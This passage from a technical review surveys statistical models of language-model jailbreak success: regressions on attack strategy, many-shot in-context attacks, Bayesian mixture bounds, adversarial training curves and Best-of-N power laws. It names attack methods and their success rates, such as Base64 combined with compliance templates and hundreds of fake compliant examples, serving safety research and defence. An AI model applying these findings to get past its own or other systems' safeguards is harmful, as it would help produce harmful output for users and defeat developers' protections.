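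According to the paper's main text, the random intercepts are for prompts and annotators, so "participant" most likely refers to the people who rated the answers. If so, the variance of 0.43 measures how lenient or strict the raters were. The formula has no separate term for the skill of the testers who wrote the prompts, and differences in their skill would presumably be included in the variance between prompts. The figures therefore probably do not show that the wording of a prompt matters much more than who wrote it.

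The variance between prompts limits what the regression can forecast. If we know only that a new prompt uses role play, the best guess for its success rate is 28.5%, but the fitted spread implies that 95% of such prompts lie between about 1% and 94%. The standard deviation between prompts is larger than the gap between role play and adding noise, so two prompts with the same strategy typically differ more than the two strategies do.

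Average rates are easier to reproduce. Averaging over the fitted spread between prompts raises the estimate for GPT-4o from 2.1% to roughly 8% with images and from 19.1% to about 28% with text, because a few unusually effective prompts raise the average. The observed rates were 8% and 30%. This agreement is a weak test of the regression, which has enough terms to fit each combination of model and modality separately, and Van Doren and Ford report no predictions for held-out prompts or models. The standard errors for the model comparisons are probably also too small. Each answer received about 16 ratings, and the regression has no random intercept for the individual answer, so it treats these ratings almost as separate pieces of evidence about the model.

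### The same wording can help on one model and hurt on another

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, came closer to varying the factors one at a time. They tested seven open-weight models with at most eight billion parameters on the 520 requests in AdvBench, switching three parts of the prompt on and off: a system prompt asking the model to be harmless, a template asking for an agreeable opening, and an attack such as Base64. In the formula, the template counts as helpfulness pressure and Base64 as confusion. The system prompt is at best a stand-in for S, since it involves no training.

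The success of Base64 depended almost entirely on the template. When the two were combined, the success rate was 96% on Zephyr-SFT, a model fine-tuned on example conversations, and 85% on a version of Mistral trained on examples of harmless behaviour. Without the template, it was zero on both models. A second judge, Llama Guard, gave lower rates with the template (58% and 61%) and also gave zero without it. If an additive formula includes a template effect large enough to fit these results, it must predict a similarly large effect everywhere else.

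Combined with an emotional-pressure attack, the template raised the success rate on Zephyr-SFT from 49% to 85%, an increase of 1.8 in logits. On Zephyr-DPO, the same model after further training on preferences between answers, it lowered the rate from 23% to 9%, a decrease of 1.1. The extra training therefore seems to have reversed the template's effect as well as lowering the overall success rate. The template also allowed the model to say that it did not know, which may have given the more cautious model an easy way to avoid answering.

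Machado and colleagues compared the configurations with Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one set of harm scores tends to be higher than another. These tests can detect a difference, but they give no coefficients and so no predictions. Some of the reported rates are also hard to reconcile, such as the 34% and 85% that two tables give for what appears to be the same configuration of a repeated-sampling attack on Zephyr-DPO. Such discrepancies are a reason for some caution about individual figures, but the dependence of Base64 on the template is too large and consistent for them to explain.

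Other experiments had similar results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 30 attacks on ten models and separately analyzes how the attack's mechanism and the model interact. Twenty of the attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests for six or more models, so many attacks transfer. But the analysis also describes blind spots specific to one mechanism.

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, shows how hard it is to isolate helpfulness pressure. Its original prompts for urgency and authority also contained procedural instructions, which might have caused violations by themselves, so a rater scoring those prompts for "pressure" would have been scoring at least two things at once. With the instructions neutralised, urgency still raised the violation rate on all three Qwen3 models tested, by varying amounts. Authority had a statistically significant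 effect only on the 14-billion-parameter model, and that was before any correction for multiple tests.

### Safety training measured in compute

S is the hardest factor for researchers outside the companies to vary, because they seldom have access to versions of a model with different amounts of safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided this problem by doing the training themselves. They used adversarial training, which means attacking the model, adding the successful attacks to the training data with the correct answers, and repeating. S can then be measured as the computing power spent on adversarial training, and the models saved along the way have increasing values of S.

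Most of their models were classifiers, such as ones that decide whether an email is spam. An attack succeeded when it changed a correct classification into a wrong one, an outcome that is simpler than a jailbreak and can be scored without a fallible judge. The attacks added a short string of optimised or random tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the text.

On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. In one case, training with 0.001% as much compute as pretraining reduced the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to below 10%, a drop of more than 2.2 in logits. The success rate also rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack, which is encouraging for fitting a curve.

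The training protected against some attacks better than others. Howe and colleagues trained models on attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably kept its protection when the string came at the start. Only the string's position changed, and with it the distance between the attack and the training data, which is roughly what C is meant to measure.

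In the formula, safety training subtracts bS·S however unusual the prompt is. These results suggest that the subtraction shrinks as C grows. If C runs from 0 for a familiar form to 1 for a completely unfamiliar one, a better formula might be

logit p = b0 + bH·H − bS·S·(1 − C).

At C = 0 safety training has its full effect, and at C = 1 it has none. This is arguably closer to the original meaning of mismatched generalization. If a prompt succeeds because safety training did not cover similar prompts, more training of the same sort should not help much. In the additive formula, prompt confusion separately increases compliance, so the formula predicts that enough ordinary safety training could cancel its effect. The revised formula would still need a term for prompts that the model cannot understand.

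### Framing as a change of weights

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) propose a different structure. They divide a prompt into its goal (the harmful task) and its framing (how the prompt presents that task). The idea comes from research on human decisions, where people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are the same.

In their model, carrying out a task has several rewards and penalties, which depend only on the goal. The framing determines how much weight each of them gets. Let r be the list of rewards, b the list of penalties and w(F) the weights that framing F produces. The language model complies if the weighted total

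w(F) · (r − b)

exceeds a learned threshold U. Changing the framing leaves r − b alone but can move the total across the threshold.

In an invented example, a model complies with a request when the weighted sum of its payoffs for usefulness and harm exceeds a threshold of 0. One request has payoffs of +2 for usefulness and −3 for harm. A plain framing gives usefulness a weight of 0.3 and harm a weight of 0.7, so the total is −1.5 and the model refuses. Another framing changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so the total is +1.0 and the model complies. For a more dangerous request, with payoffs of +2 and −10, the same change in framing raises the total from −6.4 to −0.4, and the model still refuses.

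The reframing added 2.5 to the total for one request and 6.0 for the other, whereas in the three-factor formula the same prompt wrapper adds the same amount to the logit for every request. One could test these different predictions by putting many requests into the same set of framings. The threshold rule gives only a yes or a no, but adding random noise to the total would turn it into a probability. If the noise were logistic, the logit would be proportional to the total minus U. The weighting model would also explain some of the variance between prompts that a strategy label leaves unexplained, since the effect of a strategy would depend on the request.

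Farzam and colleagues did not estimate the weights or payoffs in their decision model, so it remains a hypothesis. Their experiments were on detecting jailbreak prompts, not on predicting which ones will succeed. They built a set of 6,269 prompts in which the same goal appears in several framings and the same framing with several goals, then trained a small network to separate goal from framing in a language model's activations. The separation was partial. On Llama-3-8B, goals accounted for 37% of the variance in the part meant to represent the goal, and framings for 18%. In the part meant to represent framing, framings accounted for 22% and goals for 18%. A detector built on the framing part classified prompts as jailbreaks or harmless with 74% to 94% accuracy, depending on the model.

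### Time to jailbreak

All of these models concern the outcome of one attempt. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) instead models how many attempts a jailbreak takes. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers study the time until a patient relapses. Some patients have not relapsed when the study ends, so researchers know only that their time to relapse is longer than the study. These cases are called censored. Similarly, if ten attempts at a request have failed, survival analysis records the number needed as "more than ten" rather than "never".

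Topol sent 60 HarmBench requests to three small models, repeating each one word for word until it succeeded or had failed ten times. The survival rates were:

| Model | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The judge was a language model whose labels matched human labels on 76.5% of a separate test set.

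Topol also calculated the hazard, which is the chance that a request succeeds on a given attempt after failing on all earlier ones. For Phi-3 Mini, the hazard declined. After five attempts, 57% of requests had still not succeeded. With a constant hazard, that share would have dropped to about 32% after ten attempts, but it was 48%. Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. This seems unlikely, since repeating a prompt does not change the model's weights and the protocol starts from a fresh conversation. A declining hazard would be expected if the easy requests succeed first, leaving the harder ones.

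The study has no regression on features of the prompt, which Topol leaves to future work, but its approach is easy to combine with the three-factor formula. The formula can model the logit of the hazard, with a separate constant for each attempt number in place of b0. H, C and S would then raise or lower the risk at every attempt, and censored requests would still contribute information. The model would also need a random intercept for each request, because otherwise the gradual loss of easy requests would look like an effect of repetition.

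### No joint test of the three factors

No study appears to have measured helpfulness pressure, prompt confusion and the strength of safety training separately and then used them to predict jailbreak success on held-out data. The closest studies each cover part of this. Van Doren and Ford fitted a regression, but used categories instead of measurements of pressure and confusion, and a label for each model instead of a measurement of its safety training. Machado and colleagues deliberately varied pressure and confusion but fitted no statistical model. Howe and colleagues measured the strength of safety training, mostly on classifiers. Some regressions use continuous measurements. Those in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) each use 990,000 prompt and suffix pairs, but only one geometric feature.

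A real test looks feasible with open-weight models. Researchers could take saved versions of one model with increasing amounts of safety training, so that they know S and have the training data to calculate C. People who had not seen the results could rate each prompt for H. Researchers would then fit the regression to some combinations of the three factors and test it on others, comparing it with a version that includes interactions and a baseline that predicts only each model's average success rate. For GPT-4, adding up the separate effects gave 98% instead of the actual 56%, so the purely additive version would probably do badly on the combined attacks.

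## Bayesian models in which each part of the prompt shifts the odds

The three-factor regression adds its terms on the logit scale mainly for convenience. In Bayesian models, a similar sum follows from the assumption that a language model is a mixture of two behaviours, one safe and one unsafe. The prompt serves as evidence about which behaviour it calls for, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the chance of an unsafe answer.

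The assumption is plausible because pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer. To predict the next sentence, a model has to infer whether the writer is courteous or abusive, careful or reckless. On this view, safety training makes unsafe behaviour unlikely at the start of a conversation but does not remove it, so a suitable prompt can make it likely again.

### Deriving the odds

Let w be the weight of the unsafe behaviour before the model has read anything, so that the safe behaviour has weight 1 − w. Let U(s) be the probability that the unsafe behaviour would produce the text s, and R(s) the probability that the safe, refusing behaviour would. The chance that a text comes from the unsafe behaviour and reads s is then w × U(s), and the corresponding chance for the safe behaviour is (1 − w) × R(s). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the unsafe behaviour once the model has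 read s:

odds = [w / (1 − w)] × [U(s) / R(s)].

If s consists of several sentences, U(s) and R(s) are each a product with one factor per sentence, where each factor is the probability of that sentence given the earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds = log(w / (1 − w)) + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

The first term is the prior, which is very negative for a well-trained model. Each e is the evidence from one sentence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely that sentence is under the unsafe behaviour than under the safe one. Sentences typical of the safe behaviour have negative evidence.

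These are the odds that the unsafe behaviour is in control, which is not quite the same as the odds of a jailbreak. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, connect the two. If q is the updated weight of the unsafe behaviour, the chance of a harmful answer is

p = p_R + (p_U − p_R) × q,

where p_U and p_R are the chances of a harmful answer under the unsafe and safe behaviours. If the unsafe behaviour always complies and the safe one never does, p equals q and the log-odds above are simply the logit of p.

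In that case the prior replaces safety training in the three-factor formula, and the evidence replaces helpfulness pressure and prompt confusion. Because each sentence's evidence depends on the sentences before it, the sum holds exactly for any data. Two attacks combined on GPT-4 in 2023 did less than their separate effects suggest, but this doesn't contradict the sum, because the second attack may add little evidence once the first is present. Researchers can make predictions from the sum only if they also assume how much evidence each sentence or example adds, and they usually assume the same amount for each.

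### A theorem about the length of the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the mixture to prove that a successful prompt exists. They suppose that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and they make three assumptions:

- The unsafe behaviour has a weight w greater than zero.
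- Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- In text drawn from the unsafe behaviour, each further sentence supplies more than β of evidence on average, however long the text already is.

The first assumption rules out almost nothing, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. Most of the restriction comes from the third, which requires the two behaviours to stay distinguishable as the text grows.

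Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If w is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, then log(1/w) is 13.8, log(1/ε) is 2.3 and log 4 is 1.4. Their sum is 17.5, and dividing it by β gives 8.75, so nine sentences are enough. If each sentence adds exactly 2 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The unsafe behaviour's weight is then about 0.04% after three sentences, 2% after five, 55% after seven and 98% after nine. Safety training that made w a thousand times smaller, one in a billion, would raise the guaranteed length only from nine sentences to thirteen.

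Other defences also increase the prompt length an attack needs. If the developer draws k answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the required length grows by log(k)/β, or 2.3 sentences for a hundred answers in the example. A protective system prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length.

To test the mechanism, Wolf and colleagues needed the unsafe behaviour as a separate model, which nobody can extract from a real one, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable. They then prompted the original with text generated by the copy. Their fitted curves put the even-odds point at about three sentences, close to where the original's behaviour changed, and a standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they give possible values of 18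 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for β. Neither behaviour involves answering the kind of harmful request that jailbreak benchmarks use.

### Why existence gives no success rate

The theorem doesn't predict an attack success rate, because that rate depends on which prompts attackers send, and the theorem doesn't model this. It would hold whether one prompt in a billion worked or nine in ten. The prompt length it gives is an upper bound, so much shorter prompts may work. Its guarantee also covers only the next sentence, whereas a judge usually looks at a whole answer.

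Wolf and colleagues also have a second version that gives a probability. It limits both the average of the evidence and how much it varies, and it covers most prompts drawn from the unsafe behaviour. With the values they measured for disagreeableness, at least 90% of such prompts longer than about five sentences should work. This is a kind of success rate, but it applies only to an attacker who can sample from the unsafe part of the model. Real attackers would have to use a substitute, as the researchers did.

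Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They split each prompt into a concept (roughly what this reference calls the request) and a query (the wording around it). Their first result is a PAC-Bayesian ("probably approximately correct") bound, a type of bound that limits how much worse a trained system does on new data than on its training data. "Bayesian" means something different here, because the prior and posterior are distributions over whole language models, before and after training, not over behaviours within one model.

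The bound concerns pretraining. Let h be the share of prompts in the pretraining distribution that are about harmful concepts, L the model's average error on its training data, and r an allowance for the limited amount of data. The error is the total variation distance between the model's answers and those found in the world, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On harmful prompts the expected error is, with high probability, at most

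(L + r) / h.

If L + r is 0.01 and h is 5%, the error is at most 0.2, so the model reproduces harmful material fairly faithfully. If h is 0.5%, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The result supports the idea that pretraining leaves an unsafe behaviour in the model, provided harmful text was not too rare.

Su and colleagues base their claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable on a separate, geometric argument. They represent the model's probabilities for all its possible answers to a request as a point in a space. The point is in the harmful zone if the total probability of harmful answers exceeds some small threshold. They assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that an attacker can move the point a limited distance by changing the query. The harmful zone is then likely to be within the attacker's reach, unless safety training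 has concentrated models in an extremely safe region.

This argument gives a lower bound on the probability that a model drawn at random from those that training might produce can be jailbroken at all, not on the share of requests or attempts that succeed. The bound also depends on how far an attacker can move the point and how concentrated the trained models are, and Su and colleagues measured neither for a real model. They tested a change to fine-tuning based on the theory, which lowered the average ASR on HarmBench from 42% to 37%. This result is stronger evidence for the change than for the numbers in the bound.

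### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Researchers can measure a curve if they add evidence in equal pieces. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) did this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. The attack uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The main variable is the number of examples, n. All n examples belong to a single attempt, so n differs from the N in ASR@N, which is the number of separate attempts. ASR@N can follow a power law in N for other reasons.

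Claude 2.0 resisted five examples but consistently gave harmful answers after 256. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were also enough to get harmful answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Anil and colleagues also varied the topic and format of the examples, the size and training of the target model, and whether they combined the examples with another attack.

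To detect changes while success was still rare, they recorded the model's probability for a particular harmful answer instead of counting successes. The average negative logarithm of this probability followed

−log P = C × n^(−a) + F,

where C sets the starting level (the intercept on logarithmic axes), a is the slope, and F is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. Take C = 10, a = 0.5 and F = 0 as an invented case. The typical probability is 0.005% with one example, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256.

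Training that doubled C would lower the figure at 256 examples from 54% to 29%, but an attacker could get back to 54% with 1,024 examples. Training that halved a instead would lower it to 8%, and the attacker would need 65,536 examples to get back to 54%. Changing the slope therefore helps a defender far more than changing the intercept.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept C, which makes harmful answers less likely, but did not reduce a. One figure caption in the paper describes the intercept as decreasing, but this appears to be a mistake, since the main text describes it as increasing and the probability of a harmful answer without examples fell. Training on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, had the same effect in tests on prompts with up to 30. The floor F did not change noticeably.

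Some of the other variations are hard to explain with a formula that only counts examples. Examples from a single unrelated topic failed, but examples from a diverse set of unrelated topics worked about as well as matching examples, so how much evidence an example provides depends on the other examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes. Adding a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. If every example counts equally, the warning would have to carry about as much evidence as a large part of the 205 examples.

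The formula predicts the probability of a specific sample answer rather than an ASR. On a task where the model was to insult the user, the negative logarithm of that probability was around 100 or more, which makes the probability of that exact text less than one in 10^43. A model can insult users regularly and still almost never use those exact words. Converting the curve into an ASR would require a second relationship between the probability of a sample answer and a judge's verdict, which Anil and colleagues do not fit.

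### A scaling law with a prior in it

The power law has no term for a prior, and steady Bayesian updating would not produce it. With equal evidence from every example, the log-odds rise in a straight line, and once the unsafe behaviour dominates, its remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, therefore derived a curve directly from Bayes' theorem and compared it with the power law. For two behaviours, the probability of the next example after n examples is

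p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)].

Here ρ₁ is the prior weight of the behaviour shown in the examples, and ρ₂ is the prior weight of the alternative. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of such an example under the two behaviours. K is the learning efficiency, which lets one example count as more or less than one full update. As n grows, p(n) approaches P₁, which is the model's competence at the behaviour after fully adopting it.

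Suppose ρ₁ is 0.001, P₁ is 0.9, P₂ is 0.1 and K is 0.5. Each example then multiplies the odds of the demonstrated behaviour by (0.9/0.1)^0.5, which is 3. The probability of the next example is 10% with no examples, 26% after five and 89% after ten. The two behaviours have equal weight after about 6.3 examples, or 12.6 if training lowers ρ₁ to one in a million.

The Bayesian law and Anil and colleagues' power law predict different effects of safety training. In the Bayesian law, making the prior a thousand times smaller always adds the same number of examples to the attack, about 6.3 in this case. In the power law (with F = 0), raising C multiplies the number of examples needed for any given probability, which would be much better for a defender.

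#### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on small models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained these models from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, each with its own pattern of symbols. The training data contained equal amounts of text from each process, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be.

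The researchers then suppressed four of the patterns in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models further on the remaining pattern alone. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained the models to prefer that pattern to the others. They then put examples of a suppressed pattern in the prompt to see whether the pattern would return.

After a small amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior had shifted sharply towards the favoured pattern, but the models retained the others. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered P₁ for the suppressed patterns, so examples could no longer fully restore them. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. DPO lowered P₁ even for the favoured pattern. None of the curves fitted heavily trained models well. With the heaviest fine-tuning, the curves' errors were about 11% of the average probability, compared with less than 3% before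 suppression.

#### Accuracy against rival curves

The comparison covered the Bayesian law, the power law, and two curves that level off at both ends. The table gives the error as a fraction of the average observed probability.

| Curve | GPT-2 models, fit to all data | GPT-2 models, forecast from first 5% | Larger models, fit to all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
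| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The four curves fit known data almost equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that language models do Bayesian updating, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that they do. The Bayesian law forecasts better than the other curves from very few examples, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the curves to the first 10% of the data instead of 5%. The average error was then 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law.

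The larger models were seven Gemma and Llama models with one billion to 405 billion parameters. On yes-or-no personality questions, the Bayesian law's errors ranged from about 1% to 11% of the average probability. On HarmBench requests they ranged from 19% to 121%, with a mean of 62%, and the other curves did about as badly. Dividing by a very small average probability may partly explain these large errors. Still, these were fits to complete curves, not forecasts, and HarmBench is the only test in the set with actual harmful requests. Even there, the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed agreeable opening.

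### Later tests

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed the Bayesian law so that each further example counts for less:

log-odds = b + g × n^(1−a) + c × m.

The prior log-odds are b, and the examples' evidence is g × n^(1−a). The strength of activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers inside the model while it runs, is m. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a direct change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

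This discount makes the Bayesian law behave more like the power law. If g is 1, a is 0.5 and there is no steering, it takes 36 examples to overcome prior log-odds of −6 and 144 to overcome prior log-odds of −12. Doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas with steady updating it would only double the number.

The researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. On five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and beliefs, the predicted probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, and the predicted number of examples at which the model switched answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number. These are the best held-out results for any formula of this type. But correlation does not measure whether predictions are systematically too high or low, and the test held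 out steering strengths, not larger numbers of examples. The researchers also fitted averages over many prompts. Finally, answering "yes" to a question about narcissism is very different from complying with a harmful request.

Zhang and colleagues tested harmful requests on newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with text, images or both. They assumed that each example supplies equal evidence, and derived that ASR should rise with the number of harmful examples and with the share of examples that are harmful. They then corrected for redundancy by assuming that similar examples together supply less evidence than the sum of what each supplies alone, so ASR should also rise with the variety of topics. All three predictions held in nearly every comparison, but this is a weak test because almost any theory of these attacks would predict the same directions.

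Their figures allow a stricter test. With text examples, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. The first four examples raised the logit by 1.22, and the next eight raised it by only 0.76. If the evidence per example had stayed constant, twelve examples would have given 83%. Fitting Bigelow and colleagues' discounted formula to the first three figures gives 41% for twelve examples, which is much closer to the measured 46.9%.

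The curve could flatten because later examples carry less evidence. It could also flatten because the language model complies only some of the time even under the unsafe behaviour, or because the prior differs between requests, so that the easy ones succeed early and the rest need many more examples. An average over requests cannot separate these explanations, although they imply different success rates for longer prompts.

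Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two behaviours in the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. They grouped the activations from different prompts and found that two clusters fit better than one, three or four, after a penalty for complexity. This is consistent with the mixture assumption, but prompts with different contents may well form clusters for reasons unrelated to safety.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers a competing account without the mixture. It describes the examples as acting like a small amount of fine-tuning, which gradually moves the model's internal representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal. Its defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt, which substantially reduces ASR. As with the written warning, a formula that counts every example as equal evidence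 does not easily explain why one late addition can offset so many earlier ones. A Bayesian could reply that the safe example is unusually strong evidence, but would need to measure that strength independently to predict anything.

### The prior as a measure of safety training

If safety training changed only the prior, the prior would be a good measure of S, the strength of safety training in the three-factor formula, because it has natural units and researchers could estimate it from a model's behaviour without access to the training data. The best evidence that safety training changes only the prior is Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes the intercept but not the slope. Arora and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Llama 3.1 8B, whose instruction-tuned version has a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version.

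The paper's fitted values do not support the claim that only the prior changed. On HarmBench, the learning efficiency K was 0.015 for the base version and 0.035 for the instruction-tuned version, while P₁ was 0.85 for the base version and 0.39 for the tuned one. The tuned model therefore seems to learn faster from the examples but reach a lower ceiling. On the questions about psychopathy, the differences were reversed, with K falling from 0.155 to 0.064 and P₁ rising from 0.61 to 1. However, the fits are poor and may not separate the parameters reliably, and instruction tuning changes much besides safety.

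Wolf and colleagues estimated that β, the evidence per sentence, was five times as high for the chat version of Llama 2 as for the pretrained version. If that is right, safety training makes the unsafe behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the safe one, so each sentence of an attack shifts the odds further. An attacker would then need a longer prompt only if the training multiplied log(1/w) by more than five. The estimates use fine-tuned substitutes for the two behaviours, and Wolf and colleagues present the point as a conjecture.

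The prior also depends on things other than training. Anil and colleagues moved the intercept substantially by changing only how they labelled the speakers in the examples. A fitted prior therefore includes some of the prompt confusion factor in the three-factor formula, and it is specific to one type of request. It seems a reasonable way to compare successive versions of one model, using the same requests and format, after checking that the slope has not changed.

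The amount of evidence needed to reach even odds is a safer way to compare models, because it combines the prior with the speed of updating. Suppose one model has prior log-odds of −14 and gains 2 per example, while another has −20 and gains 4. The second model's prior odds are about 400 times lower, but it reaches even odds after five examples, while the first needs seven.

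## Extrapolating from a hundred attempts to a thousand with the Beta distribution

An attacker can send many prompts instead of putting more evidence into one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows with the number of attempts. Their attack, Best-of-N sampling, sends copies of a request with small random changes, such as altered capitalisation, until the model gives a harmful answer or N attempts have failed.

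In each attempt, both the changes to the prompt and the model's answer are random. Successful text prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average when the researchers sent them again. A request's per-attempt success probability p is therefore an average over many possible prompts.

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o was the judge, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged. The success rates with text prompts were:

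| Target | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

These rates roughly follow the power law

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side is 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.53.

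This differs slightly from a power law for the survival rate. The two agree when ASR is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is then almost equal to 1 − ASR, but they diverge when ASR is low. After 100 attempts, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a survival rate of 0.89 but a −log(ASR) of 2.2.

Hughes and colleagues describe b as consistent for many models. But in the table, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by 0.36 for GPT-4o mini and by 0.56 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a forecast for a new model needs data from that model.

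To test such forecasts, the researchers fitted the formula to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. For the image and audio versions of the attack, they predicted the rate after 7,200 attempts. The average errors were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate.

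One reason was that they simulated many runs from the recorded data, which set p = 0 for every request that had never succeeded. To correct this, they drew p for these requests at random, between the lowest value estimated for any request that had succeeded and about a thirtieth of that value. This cut the error of the text forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but with image prompts it overestimated the success rate by 32 points on the same model and by 26 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The image requests that had never succeeded were evidently much harder than this range implied.

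### How differences between requests produce a power law

If each attempt at a request succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so eventually faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an average of such curves can still follow a power law.

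If two requests have per-attempt success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, then after 100 attempts the easier one has almost certainly succeeded and the harder one has a 9.5% chance of having succeeded. The expected ASR@100 is the average, 55%. Further attempts matter only for the harder request, and even after 1,000 attempts the expected ASR is only 82%. If both requests instead had the mean probability, about 0.25, ASR@100 would be nearly 100%.

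After N attempts at each request in a long list, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, so most of those that haven't have p below about 1/N. Suppose the share of requests with p below x is x^0.4. Then 16% of requests have p below 0.01 and 6.3% have p below 0.001. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore multiplies the share of requests that have not succeeded by about 0.4, and so does every further tenfold increase.

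Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. For large N and under mild conditions, −log(ASR) falls as N^(−b) exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), so the exponent depends only on the hardest requests. For instance, b is 1 if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

They checked the theory on the 159-request data from Hughes and colleagues and found the expected exponential decline for each request. This may be a weak check, because the standard estimator of such a curve uses only the number of successes on each request, not their order, and so gives a nearly exponential curve in any case.

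Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request succeeded on this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Some of the difficulty of a jailbreak seems to come from the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Repeated runs on GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, not much higher.

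### Estimating the distribution from success counts

If the exponent depends on how p is distributed, researchers can estimate that distribution instead of fitting a line to the success curve. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting the requests into bins by observed success rate. The lowest bin held the requests that were too hard to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line.

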